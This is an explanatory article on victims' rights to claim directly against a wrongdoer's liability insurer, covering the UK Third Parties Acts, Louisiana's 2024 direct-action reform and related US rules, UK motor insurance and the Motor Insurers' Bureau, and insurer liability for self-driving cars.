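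The Court of Appeal found for the cargo owners. Lord Justice Bingham reasoned that the club had promised to cover a member who had suffered an actual loss by paying, so once the member's rights passed to the victim, the club should cover a victim who had suffered an actual loss in a different way. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith warned that otherwise any liability insurer could "drive a coach and horses through the Act" by adding a pay-first clause, even if it did not always enforce the clause against solvent policyholders.

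The House of Lords disagreed, because the shipowner had no right to an indemnity until it paid and so had none to transfer. The 1930 Act invalidated terms that changed the parties' rights on insolvency, but this clause applied in the same way before and after insolvency. Lord Goff expected market forces to stop other insurers from copying it, and the clubs assured the court that they did not use it against claims for death or injury.

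The Commissions were less confident about market forces, and one person they consulted knew of an insurer that had tried to use such a clause in an injury case. They preferred the Court of Appeal's result because insolvency prevents a firm from paying first, and the Act exists to protect victims from the effects of insolvency. They made an exception for marine insurance because governments were negotiating about it internationally. The clubs' supporters had also said that a ban might drive the clubs abroad.

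The Court of Appeal decided a large case on that exception in November 2025. In February 2019 the ship *Solomon Trader* ran aground in the Solomon Islands. The company chartering it went into liquidation in the British Virgin Islands in 2021, and in 2023 arbitrators held it liable to the shipowner, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *MS Amlin Marine NV v King Trader Ltd and Others*. The award exceeded $47m, according to Solicitors Journal's *MS Amlin Marine v King Trader*. The charterer's liability policy contained a pay-first clause. The shipowner argued that the clause contradicted the insurer's main promise, was too onerous to enforce without special notice, and was never part of the policy. The court rejected all three arguments. Section 9 did not override the clause because nobody was claiming for death or injury. The court decided the case on the clause, not on whether a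 foreign liquidation could transfer the charterer's rights.

### Late notice

Daniel Makin visited a bar in Oldham in August 2017. After he threw a glass on the floor, two door supervisors ejected him, and one of them held him in a headlock outside. He walked away, but two days later his mother found that he had suffered a stroke. His claim was worth more than £1m. Protec, the security company responsible for the door staff, had a public liability policy with QBE, which accepted that the policy covered this kind of assault. But the policy required Protec to report, within 30 days, any incident that might lead to a claim. Protec's sole director knew, or should have known, within that time that the police were interviewing his staff about an injury. He did not report it and later said the police had found no case to answer. QBE first heard about the incident in July 2020, from Makin's solicitors.

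Protec went into liquidation in July 2023, the day before the trial at which Makin proved that it was liable. He then joined QBE to the action under the 2010 Act but lost in the High Court. In *Daniel Makin v The Restaurant Muse Limited & Ors* (2025), Judge Pearce held that the reporting requirement was a condition precedent, although the policy used that label only for other terms. He acknowledged the irony that QBE's defence rested on the failings of Protec, which had caused the harm, rather than on anything Makin or his lawyers had done.

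QBE did not have to prove that the delay had harmed it. The judge considered the point anyway, in case he was wrong about the condition. He found a real chance that earlier notice would have helped QBE, because memories had faded and the door staff were now refusing to cooperate. He did not accept that earlier rehabilitation would have improved Makin's recovery. He also found that if the policy had given QBE only a discretion to refuse payment, QBE could not have shown that it used that discretion properly, because it produced no record of how it decided.

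Two months later, the High Court decided in *Hannah Archer v R ‘N’ F Catering Limited & Anor* (2025) whether a victim can use section 9 to make up for late notice. The parties assumed for the hearing that Archer had contracted a *Campylobacter* infection from a restaurant meal in July 2019 and that surgeons had removed most of her large bowel. She emailed the restaurant about it that November. Her solicitors asked for its insurer's details in January, May and October 2020, but the restaurant did not tell its broker until 17 November 2020. It then did not answer three emails from the insurer's claims handlers. The restaurant went into voluntary liquidation in February 2023, and the insurer refused cover eight days later.

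Archer argued that she had met the policy's conditions as soon as the rights under it passed to her, and that she could not have met them earlier. Judge Kelly held that the restaurant had already lost its cover and that section 9 could not revive it. Section 9 treats the victim's acts as if the insured had done them, and anything the restaurant did in 2023 would have been too late. To show the danger of Archer's reading, the insurer gave the example of a firm that fights a claim for three years without telling its insurer, loses and is wound up. On her argument, the victim could then give the insurer its first notice of the claim. The law firm HFW added in *Can a third party cure an insured's breach of policy terms?* that, had Archer won, insurers could have become liable again long after a breach had ended their liability.

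The insurer also argued that nothing a victim does before the firm's insolvency can count under section 9. The judge did not have to decide this, but if the insurer is right, a victim can give valid notice only if the firm becomes insolvent before the deadline. The government's explanatory notes give the example of a victim who notifies the insurer within the policy's time limit, but do not specify when the firm became insolvent.

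Even on the more generous reading, the victim must know which insurer to notify, and the Act gives her no right to ask until the firm is insolvent. In *Peel Port v Dornoch* (2017), a warehouse owner had a fire claim of more than £1m that would probably bankrupt the company responsible, and asked to see that company's insurance policy. The court refused, according to *Reflections on the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, a review of the cases by the law firm CMS. To meet the 30-day condition himself, Makin would have had to notify QBE within a month of the incident that caused his stroke, even though he had no right to see the policy.

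### Arbitration clauses, deadlines and earlier payments

The 2010 Act lets a victim establish the firm's liability and the insurer's in one action, but an arbitration clause in the policy can still force the victim into separate proceedings. In *BAE Systems Pension Funds Trustees v Royal & Sun Alliance* (2017), the trustees were suing several firms over the design and construction of a concrete floor when one went into administration. They applied to join its insurer, which denied that the policy covered the claim and argued that the policy required such disputes to go to the French courts or to arbitration. The judge let the trustees join the insurer without first proving cover, but halted their claim under the policy because of that requirement. According to CMS, the English action could decide only the insured firm's liability.

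The Commissions kept arbitration clauses because the insurer had agreed to cover the firm on those terms. They expected few victims to suffer, since most British insurers had promised not to insist on arbitration under their standard policies if the insured preferred a court. Marine and some aviation policies were outside that promise. In *Irwell Insurance v Watson* (2021), an employee was claiming for unfair dismissal and disability discrimination, which only an employment tribunal can hear. The Court of Appeal therefore held the arbitration clause void and let the tribunal decide the insurance dispute too.

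An insurer can also refuse to pay if the victim sues too late. When a company goes into liquidation, the time limit for claims against it stops running, and under the 1930 Act the same was true of claims against its insurer. In *Rashid v Direct Savings* (2022), a county court judge held that under the 2010 Act the time limit for suing the insurer keeps running, because the victim can sue the insurer immediately without involving the liquidator. Claims over cavity wall insulation installed in 2014 and 2015 therefore failed. Weightmans thinks the decision is probably right but notes that no court has given a binding ruling.

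An insurer that ignores the case against its insolvent policyholder risks being bound by the result. In *Scotland Gas Networks v QBE* (2024), the insured firm failed to appear at a hearing, and the court ordered it to pay the full £3m claimed. Scotland's highest civil court held that the insurer could no longer dispute the firm's liability or the amount, and Judge Pearce followed that decision in *Makin*. The insurer can still rely on defences under the policy, which is why Makin lost.

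An insurer may not have to pay victims if it has already paid the firm. In *Desai v Wood* (2025), the insurer had settled with a company and paid it before it went into liquidation (Civil Litigation Brief, *The insurer paid the company because you were claiming against it*, 2025). The company therefore had no rights left under the policy to pass on. The claimants argued that the company held the money on trust for them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but accepted that some might think its conclusion "runs counter to a common sense view of the proceedings" (No5, *Failure to ring fence liability insurance proceeds results in Court of Appeal*, 2025). Atkinson's Bill of 1929 was meant to prevent this kind of result by imposing a trust on insurance money.

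### Who should bear the cost of a firm's silence?

The Commissions had also asked whether insurers should lose some policy defences where insurance was compulsory, where the victim had been killed or injured, or where the breach had done little harm. There was little support for this. Many of those who replied thought that insurers could escape liability too easily, but saw this as a fault in insurance law generally, which should be fixed for all policyholders or not at all. The Commissions agreed and limited their exceptions to injustices that the transfer of rights would itself create. Section 9 therefore removes a pay-first clause, which an insolvent firm cannot satisfy, but does not excuse late notice by a firm that was still trading.

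Insurers can also argue that they set the premium for a policy containing these conditions. Prompt notice lets them interview witnesses, settle early and pay for treatment that may reduce the damages. QBE argued in *Makin* that making insurers pay claims they had no fair chance to investigate would raise premiums for all policyholders. Judge Pearce also saw a practical benefit in a strict rule, because it avoids arguments about whether a particular delay did any harm, which is often hard to prove.

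Victims answer that insolvency changes who suffers from the breach. A solvent firm that forgets to notify its insurer loses its cover and has to pay the victim itself. The same breach costs an insolvent firm almost nothing and may leave the victim without compensation. The threat of losing cover also gives a failing firm little reason to report claims, since it has few assets left to protect. Oddy, in *The importance of strict compliance with notification provisions*, calls the effect of such a breach "draconian" and urges policyholders to comply strictly, but neither Makin nor Archer was the policyholder.

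The Commissions thought the victim's new right to information would ease the problem, because she could learn what the policy required and do it herself. That works for duties still outstanding when the firm fails, but it did not help Makin or Archer, whose claims were lost years before they had any right to see the policy.

The argument about price is weaker for a new law than for an existing policy. If Parliament barred insurers from relying on late notice against victims, they could charge for the extra risk in future policies. Premiums would rise, and some firms might then buy less cover or none. A narrower reform would let the insurer deduct whatever loss it could prove the delay had caused. Makin might then have recovered a large part of his damages, since the judge found only a chance that earlier notice would have made a difference. Victims have the better case on late notice, because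 the insurer took a premium for the risk that injured them. Their case against an exclusion is much weaker, because the insurer never agreed to cover the risk and the firm never paid for it.

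## Louisiana and other US states: suing the insurer by statute

In most US states, as in England before 2016, a victim must win judgment against the wrongdoer before suing its insurer. Unlike the English rule, the American one does not require the wrongdoer to be insolvent, so a victim with an unpaid judgment can usually sue the insurer of a solvent wrongdoer that refuses to pay.

### Judgment first

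Liability policies in the US commonly include a no-action clause, which forbids anyone to sue the insurer until a judgment or settlement has fixed what the insured owes. State law often has the same effect. In Ohio, a woman without a lawyer sued American Family Insurance over a collision but did not sue the driver, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claims (Santiago, *Ohio appeals court affirms American Family's win over pro se crash claimant*, 2026). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit applied Texas's version of the rule to bar a suit by someone who accused an insurer of mishandling a claim about the conduct of its policyholder and the policyholder's board (Mealey's, *Claims Against Insurer Barred By Texas' No-Direct-Action Statute, 5th Circuit Says*, 2026).

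Section 3420 of New York's Insurance Law requires every liability policy issued in the state to provide that the insured's bankruptcy or insolvency does not release the insurer. Without this term, an insurer could argue that it had promised only to reimburse the insured, and so owed nothing if the insured went bankrupt without paying the victim. The shipowners' club won *The Fanti* with a similar argument.

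Section 3420 also requires the policy to let the victim sue the insurer, but only after winning judgment against the insured and serving notice of it on both the insured and the insurer. If the judgment is still unpaid after 30 days, the victim can sue the insurer for the amount, up to the policy limit. In *Lang v Hanover* (2004), New York's highest court held that a victim needs that judgment even to get a ruling on whether the policy covers the claim. Since 2009 there has been one exception. If the insurer rejects an injury claim because of late notice, the victim can challenge that decision immediately, unless the insurer or the insured brings the question to court within 60 days and makes the victim a party.

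Having to get a judgment first is hardest on people injured by failed firms. When a firm files for bankruptcy, the automatic stay halts lawsuits against it, so the victim needs the bankruptcy court's permission to obtain the judgment that section 3420 requires. A victim who cannot find the wrongdoer to serve it with court papers may never get a judgment.

### Louisiana's statute and *Watson*

Louisiana's direct action statute also began as a law about insolvency. Wright, in *Prospective or Retroactive*, traces it to an Act of 1918, which gave victims a claim on the insurer when the insured could not pay. In 1930, the year of the first British Act, the legislature let victims sue the insurer straight away, whether or not the insured was solvent. In 1950 it extended the right to policies written outside the state, even if they contained a no-action clause, as long as the injury happened in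 Louisiana.

The US Supreme Court considered the 1950 extension in *Watson v Employers Liability Assurance* (1954). Mrs Watson claimed that a home hair-waving kit she had bought and used in Louisiana had injured her. A Gillette subsidiary had made the kit in Illinois. Gillette had bought its liability policy in Massachusetts from a British insurer, and the policy had a no-action clause that was valid in both Illinois and Massachusetts. The insurer argued that Louisiana could not constitutionally override a term in a contract made elsewhere.

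The court disagreed. People injured in Louisiana would probably live there, it reasoned, and the state's doctors and hospitals might have to treat them whether or not they could pay. Louisiana therefore had a legitimate interest in the insurance meant to compensate the injured. The court also pointed out that Gillette had responded to an attempt to serve it by saying it had no agent in Louisiana. If Gillette was right, then without the direct action statute Mrs Watson would have had to sue in Massachusetts or Illinois.

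For decades afterwards, insurers were defendants in most Louisiana damages claims. But the Louisiana right was less independent of the policy than the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission suggested in 1998. The statute allowed suits only "within the terms and limits of the policy". In *Soileau v Smith True Value* (2013), the Louisiana Supreme Court held that the statute gave victims only a procedural right to sue the insurer on their existing claim against the insured.

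### What the legislature removed in 2024

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 275* (2024) abolished the general right from 1 August 2024. Under the amended statute, R.S. 22:1269, an injured person can sue the insurer only if at least one of seven exceptions applies:

- the insured has filed for bankruptcy, or someone has started proceedings to have it declared bankrupt;
- the insured is insolvent;
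- attempts to serve the insured have failed, or the insured refuses to answer or defend the claim within 180 days of being served;
- the claim is between spouses, or between parents and children;
- the insurer provides uninsured motorist cover, which pays its own policyholder when the driver at fault has no insurance;
- the insured is dead;
- the insurer denies cover, or is defending the insured while reserving the right to deny it, in which case the victim can sue only to establish cover.

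The first six exceptions come from the old statute, which normally required victims to sue the insurer and the insured together and let them sue the insurer alone only in those six situations. The 2024 Act abolished the joint suit and kept the six situations, with some changes in wording. People injured by a solvent firm that defends itself therefore lost their direct action, but little changed for people injured by a bankrupt or missing firm.

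These people must first win against the insured or settle, but unlike in New York, they do not need a second lawsuit to reach the insurer. When the court is about to enter judgment, or when the parties settle, any party can ask the court to add the insurer as a defendant so that the judgment or settlement binds the insurer too. If the insurer denied cover or reserved its rights within the time allowed, a court must first decide that the policy applies. Suing the insured stops the time limit from running for claims against its insurers.

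The legislature also deleted the sentence stating that liability policies exist for the benefit of injured persons. The new law describes the policies' purpose as protecting the insured, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024).

The exceptions for bankruptcy and insolvency are broader than the British list of qualifying events. A firm that files for Chapter 11 comes within the bankruptcy exception, and a firm that cannot pay its debts may come within the insolvency exception without entering any formal procedure. The British Commissions rejected a similar trigger as too vague, and Louisiana's courts now have to decide what a victim must show to prove insolvency. In *Terry Vascocu v. Privilege Underwriters Reciprocal Exchange* (2025), a trial judge dismissed the insurer from the case even though the victim alleged that the insured was insolvent. Two of the three judges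 on Louisiana's First Circuit Court of Appeal only sent the case back so that the victim could bring an ordinary appeal. The third, Judge Balfour, would have held that the allegation was enough to keep the insurer in the case.

### Insureds who cannot be served or do not answer

The third exception lets a victim in Louisiana sue the insurer if the firm has not answered within 180 days of being served, or without that wait if attempts to serve it fail. In Britain, a victim ignored by a solvent firm may need to petition to have it wound up. Before 2024, a victim in Louisiana could sue the insurer alone only if service "cannot be made", but now it is enough to have tried and failed to serve the firm.

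John Vajas used this exception after a car accident in April 2024. He sued the other driver, Kevin Morris, in February 2025. After three failed attempts to serve Morris, Vajas added Morris's insurer, State Farm, to the case. He then served Morris, who filed a defence, and the trial judge dismissed State Farm because it no longer needed to be in the case. The Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *John Vajas versus Kevin Morris* (2025). It found nothing in the statute that takes away the right to sue the insurer once a victim has properly used it. It also noted that the statute does not specify how many attempts at service a victim must make.

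On this reading, a victim might make one half-hearted attempt at service to bring in the insurer. That is a much lesser problem than letting a defendant delay a claim indefinitely by avoiding service. Louisiana's list does not include dissolved companies, but a victim who cannot serve one would qualify because service failed.

The victim must still know who the insurer is. Donsynia Riley, a hospital visitor, alleged that an ambulance company's crew hit her with an empty stretcher in 2021. According to her, the company would not identify its insurer before she sued, so she named "XYZ Insurance Company" as a defendant and learned the real name almost two years later. The 2024 Act requires the insured's lawyer to identify certain insurers to the victim when first responding to the claim, but this doesn't help if the insured never responds. British victims can at least demand the information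 from a broker or former director.

### Accidents before August 2024

The 2024 Act does not specify whether it applies to accidents before it took effect. Under Louisiana's Civil Code, a new law that changes substantive rights normally applies only to future events, whereas a procedural law also applies to past ones. Victims argued that they acquired the right to sue the insurer at the time of the accident and that the legislature could not remove it. Insurers relied on *Soileau*, which had classified the right as procedural.

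Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the new Act applied to lawsuits already under way. In *Howard v J&B Hauling* (2024), the victim had added the insurer to the case in June 2024, and the judge dismissed it under the Act. In *Baker v Amazon Logistics* (2024), the family of a man killed in a road accident asked to add Amazon's insurers on 31 July 2024, one day before the Act took effect. A different judge held that their request had turned a mere expectation into a vested right, which the legislature could not take away. According to Wright, several later decisions agree with *Baker*.

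Louisiana's own appeals courts have settled on the date of the lawsuit to decide whether the Act applies. In *Tanya Hurel v. National Fire & Marine Insurance Company* (2025), a charter bus had allegedly reversed onto Hurel's car in January 2023, but she did not sue until October 2024, so the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal dismissed her claim against the insurer. In *Donsynia Riley Versus Acadian Companies* (2025), the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal let Riley keep her claim because she had sued in 2022. The judges held that naming "XYZ Insurance Company" was the only way she could have used her right at the time, and that she could substitute the real insurer after the Act took effect.

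Louisiana's Second Circuit Court of Appeal, another of the state's five regional appeals courts, took the same approach in 2026. In *Molly Morgan and Robert Morgan versus Southern Hospitality Services, LLC* (2026), a child had allegedly cut herself on a razor in a hotel in May 2024, and her parents sued a year later. The trial judge thought the law unclear and preferred to preserve the family's rights, but the appeals court reversed him and dismissed the insurer from the case. In July it followed that ruling in *Kayla Davis and Genesis Schaper versus Old American Indemnity Company* (2026), where the crash happened eleven weeks before the Act took effect and the plaintiffs sued six weeks after. Neither judgment cites a Louisiana Supreme Court decision on whether the 2024 Act is retroactive, so that court could still take a different view.

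### Wisconsin: no need for insolvency

Louisiana has abolished its general right to sue a wrongdoer's insurer directly, but Wisconsin still has a similar one. Under section 632.24 of Wisconsin's statutes, an insurer that covers liability for negligence is liable to the injured person, up to the policy limit, even if no court has yet found the insured liable. The victim can sue the insurer immediately, whether the insured is solvent, bankrupt or impossible to find.

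The right applies only to policies that cover negligence, and the victim still has to prove that the insured was negligent. If the insurer also disputes cover, the judge can hear that question in a separate trial. In *Casper v American International South* (2011), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the statute applies to policies issued in other states as long as the accident happened in Wisconsin. Louisiana had adopted the same rule in 1950.

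This arrangement is a considerable help to someone injured by a firm that later goes bankrupt, because the insurer may already be a defendant when the firm fails. The victim then does not have to start a new claim or prove that the firm meets a test of insolvency.

### Which policy defences survive

Exclusions and policy limits bind the victim in all three states. The states differ more on how the insured's conduct after the accident affects the victim's claim, as the table shows.

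| State | The insured reports the claim late | The insured refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Normally a defence only if the delay harmed the insurer. The victim can give notice instead. | A defence, but the insurer must prove it. |
| Louisiana | A defence if the policy covers only claims reported while it is in force. Under other policies, generally not. | Traditionally no defence unless there was fraud or collusion. Unsettled for policies that cover only claims reported while they are in force. |
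| Wisconsin | A defence only if the delay harmed the insurer, but the claimant must prove that it did not. | Under car insurance, no defence unless the victim colluded with the insured or was a passenger in the insured vehicle. Other liability policies can still give the insurer this defence. |

New York's rule on late notice gives claimants only limited protection. If notice arrives within two years of the deadline, the insurer must prove that the delay harmed it, but after two years the claimant must prove that it did not. If a court finds the insured liable before the insurer hears of the claim, the law conclusively presumes harm. Daniel Makin might have lost in New York as well, because QBE did not hear of his injury for almost three years.

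Louisiana's courts have taken the view that a victim should not suffer because the insured gave late notice or failed to cooperate with the insurer. In *West v Monroe Bakery* (1950), the state's Supreme Court ruled that an insurer could not defeat a victim's claim on the ground that the insured had not given notice. It took the same view of failure to cooperate in 1964 and 1968. But in *Gorman v City of Opelousas* (2014), it made an exception for "claims-made-and-reported" policies, which cover only claims that the insured reports while the policy is in force. If the insured reports a claim too late, the victim has no insurance to claim on.

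In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Louisiana Supreme Court how far *Gorman* extends. Brian Hargiss had won a jury verdict against a parish sheriff and his deputies for using excessive force in arresting him. The sheriff's insurance pool had reported the lawsuit to its insurer, Princeton, as an entry in a monthly spreadsheet, but did not tell Princeton about two settlement conferences. When the pool asked Princeton to pay after the verdict, Princeton refused, arguing that the pool had broken its duty to cooperate. In *Brian Patrick Hargiss versus Princeton Excess & Surplus Lines Insurance Company* (2026), the judges could not tell whether the cases from the 1960s still protect a victim under a claims-made-and-reported policy when the insured reported the claim in time but did not cooperate afterwards.

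Princeton argues that a victim should have no greater rights than the insured. It is probably better to treat the duty to report a claim by a deadline differently from the duty to cooperate. With a reporting deadline, the insurer knows when it can close its books on a policy, and the premium reflects that. The duty to cooperate arises only after the insurer has become responsible for the claim, and the victim cannot make a sheriff cooperate.

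Louisiana has also protected victims against deals between the insurer and the insured. Nelcome Courville, who had mesothelioma, sued several firms over asbestos exposure and died before the case ended. One of the firms, Reilly-Benton, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and his family then sued its insurer. The insurer argued that its 2013 settlement with Reilly-Benton had ended its liability, and the trial judge agreed. The appeal court refused to give effect to the settlement and let the family proceed, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Court nullifies insurers agreement with insured to allow plaintiff to proceed directly*. In England, the *Normid* decision allows an insurer and insured to make such a settlement before the victim's rights arise.

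### Premiums, juries and delay

Insurers object to a general direct action mainly because jurors who know that an insurance company will pay may find fault more readily and award more money, and higher awards eventually raise premiums for everyone. Louisiana's old rules strengthened this objection by requiring the judge in a direct action to tell the jury, at both the start and the end of the trial, that insurance covered the damages claimed. The 2024 Act repealed that rule, took insurers' names out of case titles and generally stopped courts from mentioning insurance to juries. In *Louisiana Direct Action Statute Amendments Impact Rights Against Insurers and Procedural Rules* (2024), the law firm Phelps Dunbar expected the limits on what juries hear to benefit insurers.

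Claimants' lawyers can reply that jurors already assume most drivers and businesses are insured. A jury that hears nothing about insurance may also award too little because it thinks an individual driver will have to pay. The insurer usually chooses the defence lawyers and decides whether to settle, so leaving it out of the lawsuit hides who controls the defence.

The jury argument is also a weak reason for abolishing the right, because a court can keep an insurer in the case without telling the jury. In *E S & H, Inc. v. Brian Triche and Bernard Triche, Jr* (February 2026), the plaintiffs had named Zurich as the defendant's insurer in the body of their claim. The Louisiana Supreme Court allowed this, because the Act bans the insurer's name only from the title, but ordered the trial court to redact the name from anything the jury sees. The argument hardly arises in England, where judges decide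 almost all injury claims without a jury.

Claimants' strongest complaint is delay, because victims who must sue the insured first may spend years proving a claim before learning whether any insurance will pay it. Hargiss sued the sheriff in November 2018, and more than seven years later the courts still had not decided whether Princeton had to pay. Louisiana's seventh exception should reduce the delay, because it lets the victim ask for a ruling on cover as soon as the insurer denies cover or reserves its rights. An insurer that raises no objection until late in the case can still cause delay, although the Act requires it to give the insured written notice of any policy defence at least 30 days before trial.

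Premiums in Louisiana have started to fall, but it is unclear how much the 2024 Act contributed. Rosanes (2026), in *Louisiana posts first P&C rate drop this decade as litigation costs persist*, credits the state's changes to injury law in general. Arnold (2026), in *Lawsuit Abuse Reform Must Go Further in Louisiana*, reports that two Allstate companies cut premiums by an average of 7.6 to 15 per cent for more than 12,000 drivers. Arnold, a former chair of the judiciary committee of the state's House of Representatives, is campaigning for further limits on lawsuits. Neither article separates the effect of ending direct actions from the effect of other changes, such as a 2025 law that bars claims by people who were mostly to blame for their own injuries.

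Direct actions may not raise premiums much by themselves. Wisconsin lets victims sue insurers freely, yet its drivers usually pay some of the lowest car insurance premiums in the country, while Louisiana's pay some of the highest. This is only weak evidence, because the states differ in many other ways, including how often people sue. Concern about premiums is also a weaker reason to refuse direct actions when the insured is bankrupt or missing, because refusal then saves money mainly by leaving valid claims unpaid. Louisiana's legislature kept the right to sue insurers in those cases when it abolished the general right.

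## Road accidents and self-driving cars: a direct claim without insolvency

In Britain, someone injured by a careless driver can usually sue the driver's insurer directly, even if the driver is solvent and easy to find. The 2010 Act gives no such right to people injured in other ways. *Third Parties Rights Against Insurers Reformed*, a law journal comment on the Act, called this unfortunate because it gives claimants a "perverse interest" in pushing an insured wrongdoer into insolvency.

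The route to payment depends on the insurance.

| Situation | What the victim does |
|---|---|
| The policy covers the driver | Sues the insurer, the driver or both |
| The car has a policy, but the insurer could cancel it or it does not cover this driver | Sues the driver, then makes the insurer pay the judgment |
| The car has no policy | Sues the driver, and an industry fund pays what the driver does not |
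| Nobody can identify the driver | Applies to the same fund |

### Judgments that the insurer must pay

Parliament made insurance compulsory for motorists in 1930, but this did not help victims much if the insurer could cancel the policy after a crash. Since 1934 the law has required motor insurers to pay victims' judgments despite most defences under the policy. Under section 151 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988), the current rule, once a victim has a judgment against the driver, the insurer must pay it even if it was entitled to cancel the policy or has already done so. This rule would protect the victims of the short-sighted motorist whom Atkinson described to the Commons in 1929.

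The insurer must also pay if the driver was not on the policy, for example because the driver had stolen the car. The main exception is for passengers who knew, or had reason to believe, that the car was stolen. Insurers cannot rely on a term that limits cover to licensed drivers, or on terms about the driver's age or the car's condition. They also cannot rely on a condition about what the insured does after the accident, so late notice by the insured, which defeated Daniel Makin's claim against QBE, is no defence to a road victim's claim for injury. But the victim must notify the insurer no later than seven days after starting proceedings against the driver.

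The insurer's duty has no upper limit for death and injury, but is capped at £1.2m per accident for property damage. Limits on what the policy covers can still defeat a claim. In *Bristol Alliance v Williams* (2012), a driver had deliberately crashed into a building, and his policy excluded deliberate damage. The Court of Appeal held that section 151 did not oblige the insurer to pay for the damage.

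An insurer that pays more than it owed under the policy can recover the extra from its policyholder. If the driver was not on the policy, the insurer can recover from the driver, or from a policyholder who allowed them to use the car. Many of these people have no money, so the insurer often bears the loss. Motor insurers can spread that loss over all their customers, who have to buy cover.

### Suing the insurer first

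Under section 151, the victim must still sue the driver first. The EU's Fourth Motor Insurance Directive of 2000 removed that step for people injured in a European country other than their own, giving them a direct claim against the insurer, as Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor insurance* explains. A 2005 directive extended the right to accidents at home. The present Motor Insurance Directive, of 2009, keeps that right and also stops insurers from using exclusions for unauthorised or unlicensed drivers against victims.

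Britain had already gone further than the Fourth Directive required. Since early 2003, regulations made in 2002 have let victims of most road accidents in the UK sue the insurer directly, without giving up their claim against the driver. Ministers amended the regulations after Brexit so that UK residents kept the right.

The direct claim is quicker than a claim under section 151, but it is weaker because the insurer is liable to the victim only to the extent that it is liable to the insured. Policy defences that section 151 would override can therefore defeat it. In *Kelec v Kotwal* (2022), a claimant relied on the 2002 Regulations after a minor accident, and the insurer won at trial and on appeal, according to 12KBW's *Success for Cressida Mawdesley-Thomas in motor indemnity appeal*. Parklane Plowden's *Regulation 3 of the European Communities (Rights Against Insurers) Regulations 2002*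 notes that the right also does not apply if the driver was not insured on the vehicle. Law Gazette's *Dispensing with the insured* advised claimants to sue the driver as well whenever cover was in doubt, so that they would have a judgment to enforce under section 151.

### Drivers with no insurance, or whom nobody can find

The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a not-for-profit company founded in 1946, pays victims when there is no insurer to sue. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute to its costs. If the driver is known but uninsured, the victim sues the driver, and the MIB has agreed with the government to pay whatever part of the judgment the driver does not.

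A hit-and-run victim cannot get a judgment because there is nobody to sue. Suppose an unidentified van hits a cyclist and breaks her hip. Under the Untraced Drivers Agreement, which the MIB (2017) signed with the government, she applies to the MIB within the time limit for suing a known driver. The MIB investigates at its own expense and decides whether the van driver would probably have been liable. If so, it pays her what a court would have awarded, less the usual deduction for any carelessness of her own. If it rejects her claim, it must give her its evidence and reasons, and she can appeal to an independent arbitrator.

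A victim must cooperate with the investigation and report the accident to the police if the MIB reasonably asks. The MIB pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if someone suffered a significant injury in the same accident, such as one needing two nights in hospital, and it deducts £400 from each such claim. Without the injury requirement, motorists could blame an invented driver for dents they had made themselves. Passengers who knew the vehicle was stolen or uninsured generally get nothing.

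In 2017 the MIB and the government also removed the terrorism exclusion from the uninsured drivers' scheme, according to Keoghs' *Motor insurance update*. The MIB now buys reinsurance against that risk for the whole market.

The MIB's business plan for 2026 puts that year's levy on insurers at £533.1m. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) tracks more than 28 million car policies a year, so the levy amounts to less than £20 a policy. The average premium in 2025 was £564, according to the ABI's *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists*. Honest motorists pay for other people's offences, but each pays little and any of them could become a victim.

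Employers must also insure, but if an employer breaks that duty and becomes insolvent, the employee usually has no equivalent fund to claim from. A proposal for an Employers' Liability Insurance Bureau attracted some support in 2009 but did not become law. Since 2014, a levy on insurers has funded payments to victims of one disease, mesothelioma, who can find neither their employer nor its insurer.

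### When the car is driving itself

All these routes depend on a driver who was at fault. If a car's software was in control, the person behind the wheel may have done nothing wrong, and the victim would have to prove a defect in the software or negligence by the manufacturer. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 removes that burden. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. As McCormick (2022) explained in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, victims need not prove that anyone was at fault, and the insurer compensates them directly.

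Suppose a car driving itself on a motorway brakes hard for no apparent reason, and a motorcyclist hits it and breaks his leg. To claim from the car's insurer, he must show that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident and that the accident caused his injury. The insurer can argue that he was following too closely. If the court agrees, it will reduce his damages as if the car's behaviour had been the insurer's fault. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries, which ordinary liability insurance would not allow. But they get nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

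After paying, the insurer can claim under section 5 from anyone else who was liable to the motorcyclist, such as the manufacturer. Someone may therefore still have to examine the software, but the motorcyclist does not have to wait for the result. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the insurer bears that loss instead of the motorcyclist.

The Act does not define when a car causes an accident, although it includes accidents that the car only partly caused. If a child runs out from behind a parked van and the car brakes as hard as it can, a court might or might not find that the car caused the child's injuries. If the court found that it did not, victims would have to show that the car should have driven better, which would bring back much of the argument about fault.

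A victim may also need the car's data to prove that it was driving itself. The government is considering giving insurers wider access to such data, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. If the data show that a person was driving, the same insurer will usually be responsible, but the victim must prove that the driver was careless.

### Altered or out-of-date software

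The insurer can limit its liability under section 2 only as section 4 allows. Section 4 covers software alterations that the policy prohibits and failures to install safety-critical updates. It gives people outside the policy more protection than it gives the policyholder.

| Injured person | Prohibited alteration | Missed safety-critical update |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone not insured under the policy, such as a pedestrian | The insurer must pay. The policy may let it recover the money from an insured person who made the alteration or knew of it. | The insurer must pay. The policy may let it recover the money from an insured person who knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical. |
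| Policyholder | The policy may exclude or limit payment if the policyholder made the alteration or knew of it. | The policy may exclude or limit payment if the policyholder knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical. |
| Another insured person | As for the policyholder, but only if this person also knew that the policy prohibited the alteration. | As for the policyholder. |

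A pedestrian therefore never loses compensation because of what the owner did to the software. Section 4 also does not mention alterations by strangers. If a hacker changes the software without the owner's knowledge and the car then causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer apparently has to pay everyone, including the owner.

### Five years in force, and probably no claims

Section 2 has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022). In May 2026 the list was still empty.

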